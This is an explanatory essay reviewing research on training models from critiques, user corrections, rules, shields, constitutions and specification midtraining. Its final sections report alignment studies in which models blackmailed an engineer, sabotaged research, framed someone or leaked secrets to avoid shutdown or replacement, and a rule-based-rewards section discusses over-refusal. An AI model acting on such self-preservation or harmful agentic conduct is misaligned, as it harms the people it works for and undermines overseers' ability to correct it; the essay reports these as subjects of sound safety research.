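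The learner was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The main baseline, GRPO, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more likely.

| Test of first answers | Before training | GRPO | Learning from second answers | Predicting the criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
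| Shortest path through a grid | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, competition maths | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench, stories scored out of 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

When the researchers replaced the criticism with only a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, the first method did worse on both tasks they tested. This is direct evidence that the words themselves helped. However, the critic was a model with 235 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the learner, so some of the improvement may have come from its greater skill, as in distillation from a stronger model to a smaller one. A person who knows only that an answer looks wrong couldn't provide the same help.

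### How much real users' corrections help

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on real users' corrections improved scores on one benchmark, MT-Bench, but not on a harder one. It also found that, in some cases, rewriting a weak model's answer using the user's feedback was no better than having a strong model answer from scratch.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the problem lies partly in how researchers measure success. They asked two models to improve faulty answers, with and without feedback. Some faults were introduced deliberately. For example, a program removed the condition from a database command so that it would delete all users instead of only inactive ones. For answers from 1,000 real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% with a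 large model, and from 26% to 53% with a small one.

The researchers then picked out the real cases in which only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model which revision was better. It chose the fixed one 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Benchmarks that rely on such judges, including AlpacaEval, could therefore miss real improvements.

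The evidence is weaker for real conversations than for deliberate faults. Another language model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and it agreed well with human checkers on the deliberate faults but poorly on problems from real conversations. It checked whether a revision had addressed the user's comment, which favours revisions written with the comment in view. The study also did not train any models on the feedback, so it shows that corrections improve the current answer but not that they have a lasting effect.

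Many corrections shouldn't apply to other users. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model shouldn't learn to make all pasta vegan. By a model's classification, only 47.9% of the real feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question. Training on all the feedback might suit a personal assistant, but a model that serves everyone would need some way to filter out the corrections that shouldn't generalize.

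### Learning a correction without using it

Even a valid correction may not change what a model does later. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) looked for the point at which self-distillation fails. They used a copy of the student as its teacher and gave only the teacher a worked solution to each maths problem.

The solution raised the teacher's success rate from about 1% to 64% on problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 12 times in a row. But even with the solution, teachers of three sizes recognised only 13% to 26% of the faulty attempts they were shown. They could finish a problem correctly without noticing where the student had gone wrong, so they were poorly suited to correcting each token.

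The students' largest gains often didn't depend on the solution either. They occurred when the teacher was in "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and the student was not. After 100 updates, 4-billion-parameter students whose teachers saw only the problem scored 15 percentage points higher than students whose teachers also had the solution. However, a modified method that discounts the solution's influence kept some gains, so the solution was of some use.

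Qiu and Agarwal also trained students directly on corrections. A strong model marked an error in each failed attempt and wrote an instruction for repairing it. The teacher then continued from the error with a correction, and the researchers kept only corrections that passed their checks. They replaced 25%, 50% or all of the self-distillation updates with fine-tuning on these corrections. The students got better at predicting corrections for new problems. But when they had to continue from an error themselves, all three versions did worse than students trained by self-distillation alone. Training only on corrections also lowered average scores on five maths competitions, by 7.3 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.4 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

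The test was small, with only 25 held-out questions for one model and 20 for the other, and the models already answered 86% to 92% of them correctly before training, which left little room for improvement. It also concerned worked solutions and mathematical errors, not users' messages. A model told "I said YES or NO only" can already write a shorter answer, but a model that has made an error in a proof may not be able to find it next time. Song and colleagues' puzzle results show that written criticism can improve reasoning too, but their model started with far more room to improve, and they used a reward for correct answers to check its progress throughout.

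## Formal rules given to a learning agent

A correction to one answer may have no effect on the next, whereas a rule applies in every situation that meets its condition. A symbolic rule is a statement in a formal language, with an explicit condition and consequence, that a program can apply by itself. A rule for a self-driving car might be:

IF the nearest obstacle is closer than the stopping distance, THEN brake.

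A car that travels at speed $v$ and can slow down at a rate $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop. If $b$ is 5 metres per second per second, this distance is 40 metres at 20 metres per second and 10 metres at 10 metres per second. The program measures the speed and the distance, does the calculation and brakes if necessary, without anyone watching.

### Four places for a rule

A designer can bring this rule into training in four ways:

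| Where the rule goes | What happens in the driving example | Whether the learner can still break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's structure | The policy contains a formula that compares the two distances, and training sets the numbers in it | Yes, if training sets the numbers badly |
| The reward | The car loses points whenever it is too close and isn't braking | Yes, if breaking the rule earns more points elsewhere |
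| A filter on actions, or shield | A program replaces any unsafe action before it takes effect | No, as long as the program's measurements and its model of the car are right |
| Advice | The car usually follows the rule early in training and relies on it less later | Yes, once its own experience favours another action |

A shield suits a rule that the car must never break, while advice suits a rule of thumb that is often right but that the learner might improve on.

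### Advice that the learner keeps

In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let a person watch an agent and give it advice at any time in a simple programming language. For example, the person might advise it to move east and then north if an enemy is nearby to the west and an obstacle is nearby to the north. The system built this advice into the network that estimated the value of each action, and reinforcement learning then refined it. Good advice significantly increased the agent's reward at any stage of training, and further advice later increased it again.

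Many later systems for live guidance discarded each piece of advice after using it once, so the person had to repeat it whenever the same situation came up. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) had the agent store the advice instead. They tested this on Mountain Car, where a weak car rocks between two hills, with a simulated adviser whose advice was right about 95% of the time. An agent that discarded its advice received about 134,600 recommendations per experiment on average. An agent that stored each recommendation for the situation where it was given needed only 255 and learned faster.

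Rules further reduced the number of pieces of advice needed because each rule covers many situations. Two were enough for Mountain Car: accelerate right when moving right, and otherwise accelerate left. Agents given these rules learned about as well as agents given 254 recommendations. In a simulated driving task, agents given two rules, one of which was to turn right if there was an obstacle on the left, did as well as agents given 232 recommendations.

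Storing advice also preserves mistakes. An agent that always followed its stored advice started well but eventually got stuck, even though only about 5% of the advice was wrong. Bignold and colleagues therefore had the agent follow stored advice 80% of the time at first and less often after each attempt at the task, until it relied entirely on what it had learned itself. Even so, agents that received advice only about the bottom of the valley ended up performing worse than agents that received no advice, probably because they relied on it for too long.

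People can also correct a rule by adding an exception, using a method called ripple-down rules. If a person disagrees with the agent's next action, the program shows them how the current situation differs from the one that prompted the existing rule. The person writes a condition that separates the two cases, and the program attaches the new rule to the old one. The person doesn't need to know the other rules. Because people can keep adding exceptions this way, a set of rules can serve as ongoing guidance.

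Comparing two rules with hundreds of recommendations somewhat overstates the advantage of rules. The advisers were programs with their rules already written, and Bignold and colleagues didn't measure how long a person would take to write them. They expect a rule to take more time and thought than a single recommendation. They also chose Mountain Car partly because very few rules are enough to solve it.

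### RAEL: a learner that asks for rules

With persistent advice, the person has to notice when the agent needs help. In RAEL (Relational Active Advice Elicitation), the agent chooses when to ask. Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, describe the following procedure:

1. A program converts each screen image from a game into a list of facts. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine and rescues divers, these might include "a diver is visible", "facing left" and "oxygen is low".
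2. The agent plays and learns to estimate the value of each action from these facts, using decision trees instead of a neural network.
3. After each round of training, it plays some test games and calculates how uncertain its policy was in every situation it reached.
4. It shows the expert the most uncertain situation. The expert names the best action and can also say which facts make it the best.
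5. The agent stores the answer as a rule and deducts one question from its budget. In later training it follows the rule with some probability wherever the facts match, and raises the estimated value of the recommended action slightly above those of the others.

The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the policy,

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. If four actions are equally likely, the entropy is about 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.17, so the agent would ask about the first situation.

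The facts the expert picks out determine how widely the rule applies. In one example, the agent asks about a situation described by eight facts, most of them about the positions of two divers. If the expert recommends only the action "move up", the agent stores a rule that applies only when all eight facts hold. If the expert adds that low oxygen is the reason, the agent can use the rule wherever the divers are.

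The agent could ask the expert up to three questions in Kangaroo, a game about climbing ladders, and up to five each in Seaquest and a task of stacking blocks into a tower. After 300,000 training steps, the average score in Seaquest was 110 when the expert gave reasons and 40 when the expert named only actions. In Kangaroo the averages were close, at 55 and 51. A standard neural network trained with PPO scored zero in both games, although such networks typically need millions of steps. On the block task, the agent earned higher and steadier rewards with advice than without it.

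Golivand and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to write a set of good rules for each game and checked how many of them the trained agents followed:

| Advice during training | Kangaroo with an enemy | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 21% |
| Actions only | 75% | 44% |
| Actions and reasons | 100% | 75% |

This measure probably favours advice, since an expert's rules are likely to resemble GPT-5's. The games were also simplified, with no missiles or thrown coconuts. The researchers didn't test whether ordinary players could answer the agent's questions well.

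Giving a rule in advance sometimes backfired. In a version of Kangaroo without enemies, the researchers raised the estimated value of climbing whenever the agent was on a ladder. The agent learned to climb down so that it could climb up again, much like the virtual dog that paces back and forth to collect praise. In the measured comparison, advance advice did no harm by itself, but when it was combined with extra rewards, the agent followed two of GPT-5's three rules instead of all three.

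Bignold and colleagues describe a standard way to prevent such loops when a rule is added through the reward. The designer assigns each situation a number, and when the agent moves from one situation to another, its reward goes up or down by the change in that number. Climbing down a ladder then loses as much reward as climbing back up gains, so the round trip adds nothing to the total.

### Knowledge Informed Models

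A rule can also determine how the policy makes its calculations. For the braking rule, the policy might contain the formula

$$\text{brake} = w \cdot \max(0,\; m v^2 - d)$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle and $v$ is the speed. The rule fixes which measurements matter and how they combine, while demonstrations supply the numbers $w$ and $m$. Most drivers couldn't state these numbers, but they could show when and how hard they brake.

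Zhu (2026), in *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans*, a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, develops this idea. For a Knowledge Informed Model (KIM), an expert describes a strategy in ordinary language. A language model translates it into a program made of such formulas, and behaviour cloning then adjusts the numbers to fit the expert's demonstrations. For example, one instruction was that steering should approach zero as speed approaches its maximum, which is 1. The language model wrote

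$$\text{steering} = w \cdot (\text{target heading} - \text{current heading}) \cdot (1 - \text{speed})$$

so the same error in heading produces four times as much steering at a speed of 0.2 as at 0.8.

Trained on ten demonstrations, a KIM with 15 adjustable parameters landed a simulated spacecraft 89% of the time, as often as the program it learned from. It also did better than a neural network with 25 times as many parameters. In a racing game, a KIM trained on ten laps of the researcher's driving scored 922 on average, compared with 913 for the researcher. When Zhu added random errors to the car's controls, the KIM kept about 65% of its score, while an ordinary network kept much less.

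Some of this success came from very good instructions. A hand-written program produced the spacecraft's demonstrations, and the language model was given a description of that program. The language model also supplied sensible starting values for the numbers. When these were random instead, the success rate fell to 70%.

### INTERPRET: rules from ordinary users

Most people wouldn't write such a complete description at the first attempt, so INTERPRET (Interactive Policy Restructuring and Training), the second system in the thesis, lets them build it up gradually. A language model rewrites the policy's formulas when the user adds or removes an instruction, and training adjusts the numbers when the user adds or removes a demonstration. The user can read a summary of the current strategy and watch the policy drive from any starting point before deciding what to teach next.

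Zhu recruited 39 people to teach a simulated car to race around a track. Four didn't finish, and one was excluded for a result far below everyone else's, which left 17 people in each of two groups. Of these 34, 29 had little or no experience developing AI. One group used INTERPRET, and the other trained an ordinary neural network with demonstrations alone. Everyone could test their car and add demonstrations until they were satisfied, and a better final policy earned a larger bonus.

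The main measure was the policy's average speed around the track. On the track used for training, the groups reached similar speeds, but INTERPRET did better under less familiar conditions:

| Measure | INTERPRET | Demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the training track | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| Speed on ten new tracks | 8.1 higher | |
| Speed from difficult starting positions | 8.5 higher | |
| Speed with random errors in the controls | 11.0 higher | |
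| Demonstration data | 5,455 | 9,699 |
| Time to complete the task | 35.9 minutes | 28.5 minutes |

All three differences in speed under unfamiliar conditions were statistically significant, as was the difference in demonstration data. The thesis gives that data as a number of demonstrations, but the figures are presumably time steps. At the simulator's 25 steps a second, they would amount to about 3.6 and 6.5 minutes of driving. INTERPRET's users therefore drove less but took about seven minutes longer overall on average, although this difference in total time could be due to chance. The two groups rated their systems as equally easy to use.

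Zhu then used the INTERPRET group's data to test whether the improvement came from the instructions or from the language model's own knowledge. Policies that the language model designed without instructions did worse, as did ordinary networks that received only the measurements suggested by the instructions. The improvement therefore seems to have required both the users' instructions and a policy built around them.

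Demonstrations can still distort a sensible formula. In a pilot test, the language model included in its formula a number that should have been negative, so that the car would steer against its own turning and wobble less. But drivers in the demonstrations steered around corners in the direction the car was already turning, so training made the number positive and the car wobbled more. The teacher has to notice problems like this and work out their cause.

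### What a shield can guarantee

The braking rule from the start of this section would be a poor shield, because a car that waits until an obstacle is closer than its stopping distance can no longer stop in time. If the car chooses an action every half second and is moving at 20 metres per second, it covers 10 metres between choices. With a stopping distance of 40 metres, it therefore has to brake whenever the obstacle is less than 50 metres away. A shield can compute this limit from a simpler requirement, such as never hitting an obstacle, and a model of how the car moves.

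Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield by treating safety as a game against an environment that does the worst the model allows. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation, which first marks every situation that breaks the requirement. It then marks every situation from which the environment could force the agent into a marked one, and repeats this step until there are no more to add. The shield permits any action certain to keep the agent out of the marked situations.

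One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must not overflow. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds. In the worst case, nothing flows out and the tank gains 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93, a limit that nobody has to write into the rules.

The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace unsafe choices. In the second case, the shield has to stay on after training, because the learner may not have learned to avoid the actions it replaced. Unlike a classifier trained on people's vetoes, a shield needs no examples of catastrophes, but someone has to supply the model.

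Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent will never break the requirement, during training or afterwards, provided the model allows for everything the environment can do. If the real inflow reached 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102, and the proof wouldn't apply. The model can leave out details that don't affect safety, such as the cost of heating the water.

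Sometimes no action is safe in every case. A drone can't rule out every collision if other aircraft behave erratically enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields for such uncertain settings. These shields permit an action if the agent could still keep the risk below a chosen limit over a certain number of steps.

That guarantee is weaker than it may seem, as an example from Könighofer and colleagues shows. An agent takes four steps, and at each one it can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. The limit on risk is also 10%. The shield permits the risky action at the first step because the agent could choose the safe action from then on. If the agent avoids disaster, the shield permits the risky action again for the same reason. An agent that takes it every time has a $1 - 0.9^4$ chance of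 disaster, or about 34%. Stricter shields can prevent this, but they are harder to compute and may forbid actions because of past risks that did no harm.

Könighofer and colleagues also trained a simulated drone to deliver a package between buildings in the wind. With the shield's limit set to zero, the drone took a long detour. With limits of 3% and 5%, it learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or with the strictest one.

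Games are unusually easy to model because the program can run the game itself to see what will happen. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues wrote 42 safety requirements for 31 Atari games and found that the best available agents broke most of them. A shield that looked a limited number of steps ahead made the agents safer overall. Outside games, the agent often can't observe its whole situation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) extends shields to that case, but the shields still need at least a partial model of the environment.

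### Whether rules are more consistent than preferences

Rules are more consistent than preferences in the narrow sense that a program applying a rule to the same measurements twice gets the same result. People are less predictable, and even Stiennon and colleagues often disagreed with each other about which summary was better.

But before a rule can be applied, some system has to describe the world in the rule's terms. If a car's camera fails to pick out a grey lorry against a grey sky, the car can hit the lorry without breaking the braking rule. Könighofer and colleagues make the same point about shields, which can keep an agent out of any state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system has identified an object correctly.

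The terms may also be too coarse. In RAEL's version of Kangaroo, the fact "left of the ladder" is true whether the kangaroo is one step away or ten, and whether it is sitting or jumping. A rule based on that fact recommends the same action in all these cases, even when different actions would be better. Golivand and colleagues warn that this can severely hinder learning.

The person who writes a rule can also miss cases. In the driving test by Bignold and colleagues, one rule turned the car left if there was an obstacle on the right, and the other turned it right if there was one on the left. In a narrow corridor both conditions hold, and neither turn is safe. The agent could eventually learn to ignore this advice, but a shield made from the same two rules would enforce the mistake every time. Someone could add an exception, but only after seeing the problem or anticipating it.

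Rules also don't remove disagreement between people. One INTERPRET user asked for a speed of 70, while another told the car to go as fast as possible. Even the same words can produce different policies, because the system defines "fast" as the speed each user demonstrated. It can't follow an instruction to drive faster than the demonstrations.

None of these studies trained the same agent on people's comparisons as well, so they don't show whether rules lead to better behaviour because they are more consistent. Rules are most promising where sensors can reliably measure their terms, such as speed and distance. No sensor can measure whether an answer is tactful or misleading, so developers usually write rules for language models in ordinary language and rely on a model to interpret them.

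## Written principles for language models

A constitution or model specification is a document in which developers explain, in ordinary language, how a language model should behave and why. During training, a model can rewrite answers to follow the document's principles, and the rewritten answers then serve as examples to imitate. A model can also use the principles to compare or grade answers, which produces a reward.

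### Critique, revision and comparison

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the best-known version of this approach. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, began with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it would also help with harmful requests. The first stage works as follows:

1. The model answers a prompt that someone wrote to provoke a harmful answer. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
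2. The program tells the model to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law.
3. The program tells the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against hacking.
4. The program repeats the critique and the rewrite, choosing a principle at random each time.
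5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the prompts and the final answers, leaving out the critiques and earlier drafts.

Scheurer and colleagues also trained on revised answers, but their criticism came from hired annotators.

The second stage is RLHF with a language model in place of some of the human raters. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model picks the one that better fits a given principle. A reward model is trained on these choices and on human comparisons of how helpful other answers are, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual. About ten principles replaced all the human labels about harm, whereas RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels.

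Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to models trained on human labels about harm, but Anthropic's aim had changed since it collected those labels. The earlier raters had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so the models had learned to be evasive. In the new test, Anthropic told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The result shows that a few principles can convey a new aim without new human labels, but not that the principles would have worked better than new labels from people with the same aim.

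### Grading against short propositions

A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted closer control over how OpenAI's models refuse requests. They divided a safety policy into propositions that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" and "criticises the user". A language model answers yes or no to each proposition, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number between 0 and 1. The total reward is

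$$R_{\text{tot}}(p, c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p, c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p, c)$$

where $p$ is the prompt and $c$ is the answer. $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model, trained on human judgements of helpfulness. Each $\phi_i$ is the probability that a proposition, or a combination of propositions such as "ideal refusal", is true of the answer, and $w_i$ is its weight.

To set the weights, the researchers had a model write several answers of different quality to each prompt, and ranked them according to the policy. Each pair of answers adds

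$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p, c_{\text{worse}}) - R_{\text{tot}}(p, c_{\text{better}})\big)$$

to the loss, which is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. Suppose a user asks for malware. The helpfulness model gives 2.0 to an answer that supplies it, 1.2 to a refusal that scolds the user, and 1.0 to a short, polite refusal. The policy requires the opposite order. With a weight of 3 on "refuses" and −2 on "criticises the user", and a grader that is certain of its answers, the totals become 2.0, 2.2 and 4.0. The order is now correct, but the scolding refusal leads the malware by only 0.2. That pair still adds 0.8 to the loss, so training would increase the weight on refusing.

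For comparison, the researchers trained another model on human safety data. Annotators with several months' experience of similar work rated four answers to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. Members of the research team then judged the final models' answers without knowing which model had written them:

| Training data or reward | Answers without disallowed content | Acceptable requests not refused | F1 score |
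|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements of helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it counts both kinds of mistake equally. Even the model with no safety data had a higher F1 score than the one trained on human safety ratings. A developer who cared much more about preventing disallowed content than about avoiding unnecessary refusals would choose the human-feedback model, which produced no disallowed content in this test.

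Some of the unnecessary refusals came from how the researchers collected the ratings. The first model trained on them refused every acceptable request in the test. Only a third of the acceptable requests in its training data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model had barely learned that refusing could be wrong. Mu and colleagues added more refusals by hand, and the table shows results for the repaired version. A better-balanced set of ratings might have narrowed the gap further.

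The method also needs a capable grader. The largest model judged about 94% of the propositions correctly, and the smallest only 44%. The method suits behaviour that breaks down into simple questions, and Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to use for judging something like essay quality. In such cases, they suggest using human comparisons for overall quality and rules for specific requirements, such as avoiding slang.

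### Revising the rules and the data

With these methods, people write the document, look for faults in the trained model, and change the rules or the data in response. They do not judge each answer during training. This guidance is ongoing, but it happens between training runs or batches of data, and one revised sentence in the document can affect thousands of answers.

To develop rule-based rewards, the researchers labelled 518 answers themselves, compared the grader's judgements with their own, rewrote its instructions where it was wrong, and repeated the process. Each correction applied immediately to all the data, and refitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop. The human ratings needed similar revision. Some annotators, for example, preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would be useless to people elsewhere. Correcting the annotators' instructions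 doesn't correct the ratings they have already given, so the developer may have to collect those again.

A revised document can also require new training examples. *SpecAlign* (2026) describes writing these by hand as slow and expensive, and generates them from the specification instead. People still need to inspect the results, because a fault may not be visible in any single example. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wanted Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example seemed reasonable, but so many of them contained a clarifying question that the model learned to ask one even when the user wrote "What is 1+1?" The team then built a program that searches batches of data for overused patterns.

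### Giving reasons in Anthropic's training data

Anthropic's work on blackmail followed the same cycle of finding a fault and revising the training. In fictional tests, models including Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that this happened mainly because almost all the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations without tool use. In unfamiliar situations, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters, many of which come from science fiction. In one test it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

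The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took a harmful action in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They first tried training on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios. Claude wrote the scenarios and responses, and a language model removed responses in which the AI took the harmful action. Training on about 10,000 examples reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

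Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting examples with the preference model (another name for a reward model) from Anthropic's RLHF training. This worked even less well. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how an AI should behave in such situations. The test shows a weakness in that particular model, but it isn't a comparison with RLHF, because nobody gave new feedback on these scenarios.

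The researchers next changed how they generated the responses. They gave Claude extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about its uncertainty, then removed these instructions before training. The model therefore learned to respond without the instructions as it had with them, much as self-distillation teaches a model to answer as if it had seen a demonstration. The new responses were more likely to explain the ethical reasons for a choice, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

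| Training data | Amount | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
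| The same kind of advice without the final rewrite | Not given | 19% |

The advice examples are the most interesting because they look so different from the test. In them, a user faces a dilemma and Claude only gives advice. One user runs cybersecurity for a power grid and wants to let software respond to attacks without waiting for human approval. Claude declines to choose a limit for the automatic responses. It asks what caused an earlier automated outage and suggests letting the software take small, reversible steps while people approve the larger ones.

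To make each example, Claude generated a scenario from a section of its constitution, drafted and revised the user's message, and wrote an answer. It then reread the conversation and the section, and rewrote the answer to follow the section more closely. Skipping the revision of the user's message made little difference, with a misalignment rate of 2%. Without the final rewrite of the answer, the rate was 19%, almost as high as with no additional training.

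This is strong evidence that the quality of the answers mattered far more than the number of examples. It is weaker evidence that the reasons made the difference, which is what the paper's title suggests, because the extra instructions and the final rewrite could also have changed an answer's tone, caution or level of detail. A more direct test would be to train one model on the rewritten answers and another on the same answers with the reasons removed.

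The advice data also improved behaviour in a broader automated assessment, more than either set of examples that resembled the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Training on scenarios close to a test can therefore hide a problem without solving it.

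### Teaching the document before the behaviour

Examples of good behaviour can fit several different principles, so model specification midtraining teaches a model what its specification contains, and the reasons behind it, before the model sees the examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) add this stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. A language model writes varied documents that discuss the specification, and the new model trains on them by predicting the next token, as in pretraining. Fine-tuning on conversations then shows it how to act on what it has learned.

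In a small experiment, researchers wrote two specifications that recommended the same preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One justified them by affordability and the other by loyalty to American culture. The researchers trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on documents about one specification. They then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese, so the conversations alone couldn't make the models differ. The model trained on the affordability specification preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other supported more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

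The researchers then wrote a specification about self-preservation. It explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may be replaced. It could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company secrets. The table shows how often two Qwen models took the harmful option. The baseline was fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, a method based on deliberative alignment.

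| Model | Original | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to this. With the documents, fine-tuning also needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach a given result, depending on the model and the type of fine-tuning. But with up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached nearly the same low rate without the documents. The advantage of the documents may therefore shrink when a developer does a lot of fine-tuning, although both methods did so well that this test could no longer distinguish between them.

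Two details make the result narrower than it first appears. The specification and the test were both about self-preservation, although the training documents and conversations looked nothing like the test. One of the researchers also explains in the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* that the Qwen models had already learned to follow instructions before they were trained on the documents. In the intended design, as in the cheese experiment, a model is trained on the documents before it learns to be an assistant.

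Li and colleagues also compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another explained the reasons for them, and a third, as long as the second, added detailed subrules. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. With rules alone, 20% of Qwen2.5's responses misused a safety rule to justify a harmful action. This fell to 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explaining the reasons seems to make rules harder to misuse.

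Kutasov and colleagues had similar success with Claude's constitution. Their documents included imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and they added stories about AIs that behave well. In the best version, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These rates aren't comparable with the 22% in the earlier experiment, because the models' only other training was generic chat training. Documents also taught the constitution's contents better than question-and-answer conversations containing the same information. But the models gave different answers when asked what they thought and what Claude thought, so they had not fully connected what they had read about Claude to themselves.

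### OpenAI's test of midtraining

OpenAI published less encouraging results in March 2026, two months before Anthropic's. The idea came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The effect was weaker after post-training but didn't disappear.

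OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which fictional AIs choose the right action. A second trained on the same number of documents in which they choose the wrong one, and a third skipped this stage. All three then received fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems, but no safety training.

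On multiple-choice questions like the scenarios in the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were small. In more realistic conversations, the model trained on examples of good AI behaviour and the one trained on examples of bad behaviour mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad behaviour did best. On agentic tasks, the average scores of all three were statistically indistinguishable. The researchers suggest that the documents may have helped mainly by drawing the model's attention to alignment, regardless of how the fictional AIs behaved.

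### Where the laboratories agree and differ

Both laboratories found that documents can change behaviour in situations that resemble them. Their findings on blackmail also partly agree. In OpenAI's blackmail test, the copy trained on good behaviour did better than the copy trained on bad behaviour, and both did better than the copy without documents. The laboratories differ mainly on how far the effect spreads. Anthropic's researchers found improvements across a broader assessment, and these lasted through reinforcement learning, while most of the differences OpenAI found disappeared outside the original scenarios.

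The results most likely differed because of the training that came after the documents. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Li and colleagues found that documents did little without fine-tuning on good behaviour, and Anthropic's reinforcement learning used tasks designed to reduce harm. The documents also differed, since Anthropic's discussed a particular model's constitution and OpenAI's described fictional AIs in general. But giving reasons can't fully explain the different results, because OpenAI's documents also explained why each AI rejected the alternative. No experiment has varied the documents and the later training separately.

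Kutasov and colleagues mainly compared their models with ones that weren't trained on Anthropic's documents, so part of the improvement might have come from training on any text about AI ethics. OpenAI's use of documents about bad behaviour raises the same possibility. The cheese experiment suggests that the content matters too, because its two models were trained on equally relevant documents and learned different values.

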